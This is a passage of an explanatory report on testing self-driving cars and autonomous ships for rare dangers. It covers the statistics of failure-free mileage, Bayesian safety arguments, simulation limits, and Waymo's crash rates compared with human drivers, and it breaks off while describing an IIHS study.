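# Why rare dangers are hard to test for in self-driving cars and autonomous ships, and what simulation can and cannot show

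## Rare dangers on roads and at sea, and the tests used to look for them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can drive a vehicle by itself within stated limits. An autonomous ship has a navigation system that can act without human intervention for at least part of a voyage. Self-driving cars are further along than autonomous ships. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The first international rules for autonomous ships date from May 2026. They are the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code is voluntary for now, but a mandatory version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according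 to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

Self-driving cars and autonomous ships nearly always operate in harmless conditions, and the situations that lead to serious accidents are so rare that a trial of practical length may include none of them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that the rarest events are often the ones that matter most in deciding whether to release a vehicle. A developer can therefore drive millions of test miles and still be very unsure how safe the system is.

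### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car runs through a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects and road features, while localisation software estimates where the car is and how it is moving. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next. A planner then picks a path, and a controller converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. The car moves, the sensors measure a slightly different scene, and the loop starts again. Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, replace part or all of this chain with a single learned step from sensor data to driving commands.

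A ship's loop is similar but slower, since a large ship can need minutes to turn or stop. The IMO divides the work into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Situational awareness covers perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting how they will change. When avoiding collisions, a ship must follow the COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which include rules on which of two ships gives way.

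Engineers can check conventional software against a specification. If the specification for a brake controller gives the pressure required at each speed, a reviewer can compare the program with it line by line. Reviewers cannot check a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No line of code defines a pedestrian, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels to compare the network with. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. A reviewer could not have found this problem by reading the code.

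Correct behavior is also hard to specify for planning, whether or not the planner is learned. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this is correct driving depends on how much danger the violation creates for people nearby, and on whether the specification absolutely bans running red lights.

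Rare dangers are hard to train for as well as to test for. Liu and Feng quantified the effect on training in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Training improves a network in small steps, and each step uses an average over a batch of examples to estimate the direction of improvement. Let *p* be the share of safety-critical examples in the data, and define the rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, so that one critical example in a million gives *r* = 6. Suppose the ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the direction of improvement. Then, under one further simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 10^*r* times what it would be if the trainer set the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. For *r* = 6, that is a factor of a million. Liu and Feng made these assumptions to simplify the theory, and real training will not satisfy them exactly. Still,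 the increase in variance is hard to avoid, and it grows as a system becomes safer, because the system meets fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

### Some terms

The *system under test* is the driving or navigation system being tested. Its *operating domain*, usually called the "operational design domain" or ODD by engineers, is the roads or waters, weather, speeds and traffic for which its makers designed it and an authority approved it. *Exposure* is the amount of operation observed, in miles, hours, voyages or ship-years. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure, so two failures in ten million miles give an estimate of 0.2 per million miles. A *failure mode* is a distinct way the system fails, such as entering a flooded road. A *scenario* describes a place, its conditions, the other road users or ships, and how they all move over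 time.

"Failure" here means any behaviour that breaks a stated safety requirement, even when every part works as built. IMO uses the word more narrowly, for an item's loss of the ability to perform its specified function, and calls flaws and oversights in a system's structure "systemic failure". Most of the concern about learned systems is over these flaws and oversights.

### Two problems that share the word "rare"

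Every test designer knows that a child may run out from behind a parked car, and can describe the event with a few numbers: the car's speed, the distance at which the child comes into view, and how fast the child runs. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres a second, so a child who appears 20 metres ahead leaves about a second and a half. Testers can stage the event with a dummy, or simulate it ten thousand times with different distances and speeds, and each additional run shows more exactly when the car can stop in time. More driving also helps, since an event that happens once per million miles will occur about ten times in ten million miles. The danger is real (the Los Angeles Times reports that a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica early in 2026), but its rarity only leaves testers short of data, and they know which data they need.

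An *unlisted situation* is a different sort of problem. It is a kind of situation that the designers of the tests did not think of. Koopman has an example made entirely of ordinary things. A person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all in any respectable training set, and a team could run the fixed-sign test a million times, pass every time, and learn nothing about the worker. (Of course, now that Koopman has written the example down, it is no longer unlisted. That is a difficulty with all examples of this kind.)

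The same thing happens at sea. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports on a ship controller that learned by trial and error in simulation. It was tested on three encounters, with a ship approaching head-on, crossing from starboard or crossing from port, in 100 slightly varied runs of each. The controller behaved correctly in all 300. If the runs were independent, 100 passes out of 100 in one encounter would still be consistent with a true failure probability of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and 1,000 out of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent. More trials therefore give a better estimate for the head-on encounter, but if the test contains only ships, they do not show how the controller would handle a lost shipping container floating half-submerged in the channel. The paper does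 not guarantee that the good behaviour carries over to more complex scenarios.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) uses the term "unknown scenarios" for situations that nobody listed in advance, and notes that in conventional vehicles, including those with driver assistance, the human remains responsible for handling them. Without a driver, that responsibility passes to the system or to a remote supervisor. For ships, the IMO code requires predefined fallback states, which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved limits. But these states address failures or conditions "identified at the design stage", so they also depend on a list made in advance. The code also calls for tests with unexpected inputs, which go somewhat beyond that list, but someone still has to think of the inputs.

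The line between listed and unlisted situations is less clear than these examples suggest. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the regulator's account in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but still fail to stop. The software could therefore recognize standing water but lacked the right response when water on a faster road was too deep to cross. Whether that counts as a listed situation depends on how finely one divides the list. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the software. Later recalls involved roadworks and police officers, which Waymo presumably already knew about. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction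 zones* reports that a June recall followed several drives past ramp-closure signs into such zones. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported two more recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for not staying stopped at a police officer's hand signal.

Situations can also be divided more finely than words can describe. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case may be a whole driving situation or just a change in one patch of an image, and that nobody can anticipate every rare case in an open operating domain, especially at the level of pixels. It also distinguishes rare cases from difficult ones. A network may handle a rare case well without having trained on it, and may miss an almost entirely hidden pedestrian in a camera image however many such images the training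 data contains.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds to examine how much it helps simply to drive more and fix whatever goes wrong. In both worlds, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles.

- In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing contain each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
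- In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles reveal about 1 per cent of them. The engineers fix every one they find, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) uses the term "heavy tail" for a distribution with very many individually rare surprises, and warns that such a distribution could make a simple drive/fail/fix process unworkable. Liu and Feng argue instead that the shape of the distribution is not essential, and that the trouble comes from dangerous events being rare in a space with very many variables. Their view seems right for training a network or estimating how often a known failure happens, but wrong for discovering unlisted situations by driving. Koopman's two worlds have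 the same overall rate of surprises and differ only in how that rate is divided up, yet testing succeeds in one and fails in the other.

If the real world is more like the second one, some gaps in the requirements will remain at release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reaches that conclusion and proposes that the definition of safety include finding and closing them throughout a vehicle's life.

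### Where testing happens

Developers test in five main settings. Most programmes use several of them.

| Setting | What it can show | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of recorded data | Whether new software detects what real sensors recorded | Little per run, once someone has collected and labelled the recordings |
| Closed-loop simulation | How errors develop when the system's actions change what it meets next, up to and including a crash | Little per run, many runs at once; building good models of roads, traffic, sensors and vehicles is the expensive part |
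| Hardware or a real vehicle coupled to a simulator | Whether the real computer, brakes or steering cope with virtual dangers | Real equipment, running no faster than real time |
| Test tracks and sheltered waters | How the complete car or ship behaves in a staged encounter | Staff, dummies or target boats, and days of work for a small number of situations |
| Supervised public operation | How the system handles traffic that nobody arranged, unlisted situations included | Years of driving or sailing, with the public exposed to any failure |

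In a replay, the recorded traffic moves exactly as it did on the day, whatever the new software would have done. If the software would have braked, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which replay-style and closed-loop evaluations differed on which inputs cause failures. In a closed-loop simulation, the traffic can respond to the software, but the simulation depends on models, and what happens in it may differ from what happens on the road (the reality gap).

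If simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, dangerous events are as rare in the simulator as they are in reality. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) makes the same point about physical test grounds. Testers therefore have to seek out dangerous scenarios, either by choosing them themselves or by having a program search for them. In *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021), Porres, Azimi and colleagues reviewed ten years of proposed ship navigation algorithms and found that most relied on simulation for testing, often with only a few handmade scenarios. The IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but does not accept simulation as a replacement for the trial.

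### What to ask of a test

Tests for rare dangers can estimate how likely a failure is or search for examples of one. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* estimates a probability. Let *X* stand for the traffic conditions and the behaviour of the other vehicles, *P*₀ for a probability distribution over them that represents normal traffic, and *f*(*X*) for a measure of safety, with low values meaning danger. The quantity to estimate is *p* = *P*₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ γ), the probability that safety falls to some threshold γ or below. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) instead searches for failures. It defines a scenario as the path of the ship under test together with one path for each other ship, and looks for combinations that end in a collision. Even if a search like this finds fifty collisions, engineers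 may not know whether to expect one a week or one a century. They might also get a reassuringly small probability estimate that doesn't identify any failure mode they could fix.

The estimated probability holds in service only if *P*₀ matches the traffic in the operating domain and *f* is roughly the same in the simulator as it would be on the road. A collision found by the search is relevant in service only if it could happen on the water. Finding no collisions is informative only if the search was thorough and its scenario description could include the danger. This search describes only the ship under test and other ships with paths, so it could not produce the floating container however long it ran.

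## How many miles a safety claim needs

The most direct way for a company to estimate its cars' failure rate is to drive them on real roads and count the failures. This requires no simulator or list of scenarios. Unlisted situations occur in that driving about as often as they will in service, so the count reflects them too. But the cars have to drive very far.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want a failure-free run long enough that a car with failure probability *p* would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is nearly −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Supporting a claim of at most one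 failure per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure.

Testers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a car with a rate above *p* would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The probability that the car is safe need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe about the car before the test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the rule to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the rule gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. At a lower confidence level of 50 per cent, which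 Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

Many good cars would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. A car twice as safe would pass 22 per cent of the time, and a car ten times as safe 74 per cent. A developer is therefore likely to pass only if the car is far safer than the claim requires. If one death occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles in total.

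### Measuring a rate, or beating one

A record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so testers must observe failures to measure the rate itself. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary from their average by about the square root of the count. With *x* deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is therefore about 1.96√*x*, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. A 20 per cent margin requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 400 years.

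Showing that a car is safer than human drivers also takes many miles. If the car really is 20 per cent safer, with 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show the difference. Over that distance the car would have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54, and chance alone typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven either way. Even then, the car would pass the test only half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would need more than 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if it were only 5 per cent safer.

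| What the tester wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than this, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than this, with an 80 per cent chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

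These figures follow correctly from the formulas, but the human benchmark is less certain. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat the benchmark when testing began might not beat it at the end. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Drivers report only some of their injuries and crashes, and there is conflicting evidence on how many go unreported. A tester who accounted for the uncertainty in the human rate would need even more miles.

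Regulators could also set an easier test, such as one Kalra and Paddock mention, in which a car must be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If regulators allowed it to be up to 20 per cent worse, and it was really 20 per cent better, the same formula gives 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the 11 billion, because the gap to detect is twice as wide.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/*p* rule has four premises: a constant failure rate, independent miles, test miles that resemble service miles, and software that does not change.

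A car's failure rate is never constant, since a mile of empty motorway is safer than a mile past a school at closing time. The rule still works for a mixture of easy and hard miles, as long as the car meets the same mixture in service. If the failure probabilities of the individual miles are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the probability of a clean record is about e^−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*), which for a given number of miles depends only on their average.

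The mix of conditions in testing usually won't match the mix in service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wet nights make up 1 per cent of the test miles and 10 per cent of the service miles, and that the car fails 20 times as often on wet nights as at other times. Its failure rate in service is then 2.4 times its rate in the test, and 275 million clean test miles support only the weaker claim that it causes at most about 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. In practice, nobody knows how much more often the car fails on wet nights. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that engineers could not carry a reliability estimate from one environment to another, or even say how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software.

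Test miles also differ from service miles because a trained driver is ready to take over. When the driver does, the company has to reconstruct what the car would have done alone. Counting takeovers is no substitute for this, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Drivers sometimes take over without need, and sometimes miss a danger and avoid a crash only by luck. They may also become less alert as the software improves, which reduces takeovers without making the car safer.

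Independence fails when one cause produces several failures. Deaths are not fully independent, since one crash can kill several people. The problem is more serious in a fleet with identical software, because a storm that floods a dozen roads can make a dozen cars fail in one night. If deaths came in bursts of ten, the bursts would be ten times rarer than the deaths, and a tester would need 2.75 billion clean miles to rule out the same death rate, ten times as many as if deaths were independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. A few failures can even help this assessor if they are scattered and a long clean run follows. Correlation then becomes less plausible, because correlated miles would have brought more failures, and the assessor's confidence can eventually approach certainty.

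The last premise is that the software stays unchanged, but the purpose of most test driving is to find faults and fix them. A death during testing would almost certainly lead to new software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the program. Engineers can rule this out only by running the fixed program for a long time, so strictly speaking they have to restart the count of failure-free miles after each change.

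### The same limit in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this arithmetic long before self-driving cars. An often-quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion (10⁹) hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as a reasonable target because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they doubt whether anyone can show that a system containing complex software meets it.

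In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

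Cars have an easier target than airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 270 times the airliner limit. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so matching human drivers would not quite require ultrareliability, but being a hundred times safer would. Because the target is easier, testing for human-level safety with 100 cars takes years or centuries rather than millions of years.

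Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the need for very long tests, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and those that remain rarely cause one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

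Another hope is redundancy. Suppose that three teams each write the same program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 100 hours. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would need the same impossible amount of testing as before.

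Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how little a failure-free record adds to an assessor's confidence. They assumed that the assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the assessor should put the probability of a further time *t* without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* = *t*₀, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds of another thousand. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million without failure must already have believed in roughly even odds before the test.

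These results concern very low failure rates in systems that run continuously. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli describe an exception in which a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. The testers could then demonstrate a failure rate in the airliner range in about 16 months. This exception doesn't apply to a car's software, which handles many inputs a second.

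### Starting from what the assessor knows

Companies know something about a car before they put it on public roads. The 3/*p* rule does not account for this knowledge, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it using the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Assessors often choose a prior that makes the mathematics easy, and such a prior includes many assumptions that they have no grounds for.

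Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Call the design goal ε, the failure rate in the claim *p*, and the prior confidence in the goal θ. After a clean record, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate only just above *p*. (A much more dangerous car would be easier to rule out, because it would probably have had a fatal crash by now.) The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at θ to 1 − θ. Each clean mile is slightly more likely for the better car, and *n* of them multiply the odds by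 about e^((*p* − ε)*n*). A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles needed are

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε).

Zhao and colleagues consider a car designed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and calculate how many clean miles it needs to support a claim that it is at least as safe as they are. If prior confidence that the car meets its design goal is 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1 and must rise by a factor of 2.1 to reach 95 per cent confidence, which takes 69 million clean miles. If prior confidence is 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9 and must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million.

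The mileage the formula requires depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 50 per cent requires 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. A prior of 95 per cent requires none, since the assessor is already as confident as the claim requires. Raising the prior from 90 to 95 per cent therefore removes the need for 69 million miles of driving. The method never supports a claim stronger than the design goal, however many clean miles the car drives.

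Solving the general form of the equation for one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The least favourable prior now puts its 90 per cent on a car with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. A death all but rules that car out, so the figure depends on an assumed minimum rate that nobody can measure. The least favourable prior also changes with the quantity being assessed. An assessor who uses the least favourable prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in a limit will get an answer that is too optimistic.

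### Where prior confidence could come from

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the method for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It concludes that the method could make testing feasible when confidence is already relatively high. For a car, that means already having good grounds for 90 per cent confidence in a rate of one death per 9.2 billion miles.

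A track record could hardly supply this. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, someone who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. To reach 90 per cent, a company would need eight earlier designs that all met the goal, and confirming just one of them by failure-free driving alone would take 27.5 billion miles.

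Zhao and colleagues put more weight on design. They have in mind a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned driving software, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify simple software by conventional methods, and could check how often similar verified systems later turned out to have faults. Simulation without failures would add some confidence, depending on how much they trust the simulator.

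This is the best approach available, but it depends on the subsystem staying simple. A monitor that stops the car when the main computer crashes is easy to verify, but one that stops it short of a flooded road has to recognise deep water, which requires perception software with the usual problems. The 1993 warning about redundancy also applies, because an unlisted situation may cause the driving software and the monitor to fail together. The figure of 69 million miles shows how useful a strong argument from design would be, but nobody has yet shown that a car's designers can make one.

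### Carrying old miles over to new software

Setting the count back to zero after every update seems too harsh when the change is small. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case by adding one more statement from the assessor, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to claim human-level safety with 95 per cent confidence. To make the same claim, the new version then needs:

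- no further miles, if the assessor is certain that it is no worse
- about 19 million clean miles, if the assessor is 99 per cent confident
- about 170 million, if the assessor is 80 per cent confident (nearer 177 million if one solves their equation).

Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need more than ten months to drive the 19 million miles and about eight years to drive the 170 million. A company that updated its software every few months would never finish, even with 99 per cent confidence in each update.

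The new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor had a 90 per cent prior that the old version met the design goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Adding clean miles to the old version's record helps the case for the new version up to a point, and then weakens it. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and under the least favourable prior the remaining doubt then falls on the new one.

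The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to another city. In both cases the assessor needs a basis for the 99 or 80 per cent figure. A history of steady improvement is not enough, since one update can break the trend and nobody will notice until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest rerunning old tests and carrying out intensive simulation before each release.

### A larger fleet

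The 400-year figure in Kalra and Paddock's report is based on a fleet of only 100 cars. On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called that calculation "just silly". He proposed 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day at 25 miles per hour on 250 days a year. They would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 8.8 billion in 14 years. At the same pace, 275 million miles would take a little over five months.

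Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were considering whether to allow mass operation, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars exists only after someone has allowed it. He compared this decision with certifying an airliner. Accident statistics show that most types of large airliner have turned out safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be an exception.

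Strigini is right about the order of events, and a larger fleet does not reduce the number of deaths that the evidence requires. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 96 deaths, whether 100 cars accumulate them over centuries or 100,000 cars over 14 years. The same premises must also hold for the larger fleet, and its software is very unlikely to stay the same for 14 years. Jones's arithmetic does hold for cars already in service, which now include robotaxis.

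Strigini accepts that the calculation is normally wrong to assume that the car and its driving conditions stay the same. He defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale, and recommended starting with pilot studies and changing regulations as evidence comes in. According to Strigini, another RAND report favours adopting the cars quickly despite that uncertainty, so that roads become safer sooner. People on the road today would then take on a risk for the benefit of people on the road later, which raises an ethical question that test driving cannot settle.

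## What the driving record of robotaxi fleets shows and misses

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is just short of the 275 million miles they would have to drive without a death to support a claim that they are as safe as human drivers. Waymo publishes the mileage on its safety impact page, along with crash rates for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives a much better estimate of the injury rate than of the death rate.

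### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts any crash in which something touched the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95 per cent interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent (85 to 99) |
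| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent (77 to 85) |
| Someone suffered any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent (79 to 85) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat crashes as independent and the human figures as exact, so they show only how much chance could have affected Waymo's count. Three serious crashes are consistent with a true fleet average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, and even the top of that range is far below the human figure of 58.

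The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The improvement also varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 12 collisions with other vehicles in which an airbag deployed, compared with 241 expected for human drivers. For head-on collisions, the figures are 9 and 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. (Two federal agencies are investigating the collision with the child in Santa Monica.) Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

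Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo submits its crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and offers the data behind its comparisons for download. Its researchers also published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

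### How the human comparison is built

The human crash rates come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so this weighting raises the human rate wherever Waymo's cars drive mainly in those districts.

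Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the city. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are nearly the same in both cities, at 0.67 and 0.56, but that is 90 per cent lower than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix. The difference between those percentages mostly reflects how often people crash in each city.

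The human figure for injury crashes also includes an estimate of the crashes that police never hear about, which NHTSA puts at 32 per cent of the total. Robotaxi companies must report all their injury crashes. Without the estimate, the expected human total would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national figure, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If police miss some of those too, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

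The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashed vehicles or collisions. When two human drivers collide, Waymo counts two crashed vehicles, because the human mileage includes the miles of both. A Waymo car that collides with a human driver counts once, because Waymo's total includes only its own cars' miles. Counting collisions instead would be a mistake, which would divide the human figure by about 1.8 and shrink the reduction in injury crashes to 68 per cent. Even with this mistake and no correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 53 per cent lower than the human rate.

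The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Careful drivers crash less often, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Their injury-crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's. The age of the human-driven cars seems to affect the comparison less. A study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, which Waymo cites, found that its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

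Waymo cannot adjust its comparison for time of day, because the mileage data do not show how much people drive at each hour. Crashes are more common late at night, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should if its cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and better if they do less. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much.

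The record also reflects more than the driving software. Remote staff give the cars extra information in unusual situations, and Waymo decides where and when the cars may drive. Waymo pools miles from several software and hardware versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The record therefore describes Waymo's service so far, and the latest software may perform differently in a new city.

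### The insurance institute's study

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) adjusts for unreported crashes by removing from the robotaxi count those that a person would not have reported to the police, rather than by raising the human count.

Researchers read the written account of each crash and judged what a reasonable person would have done. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an airbag deployment always qualified a crash for inclusion, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They kept about 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation.

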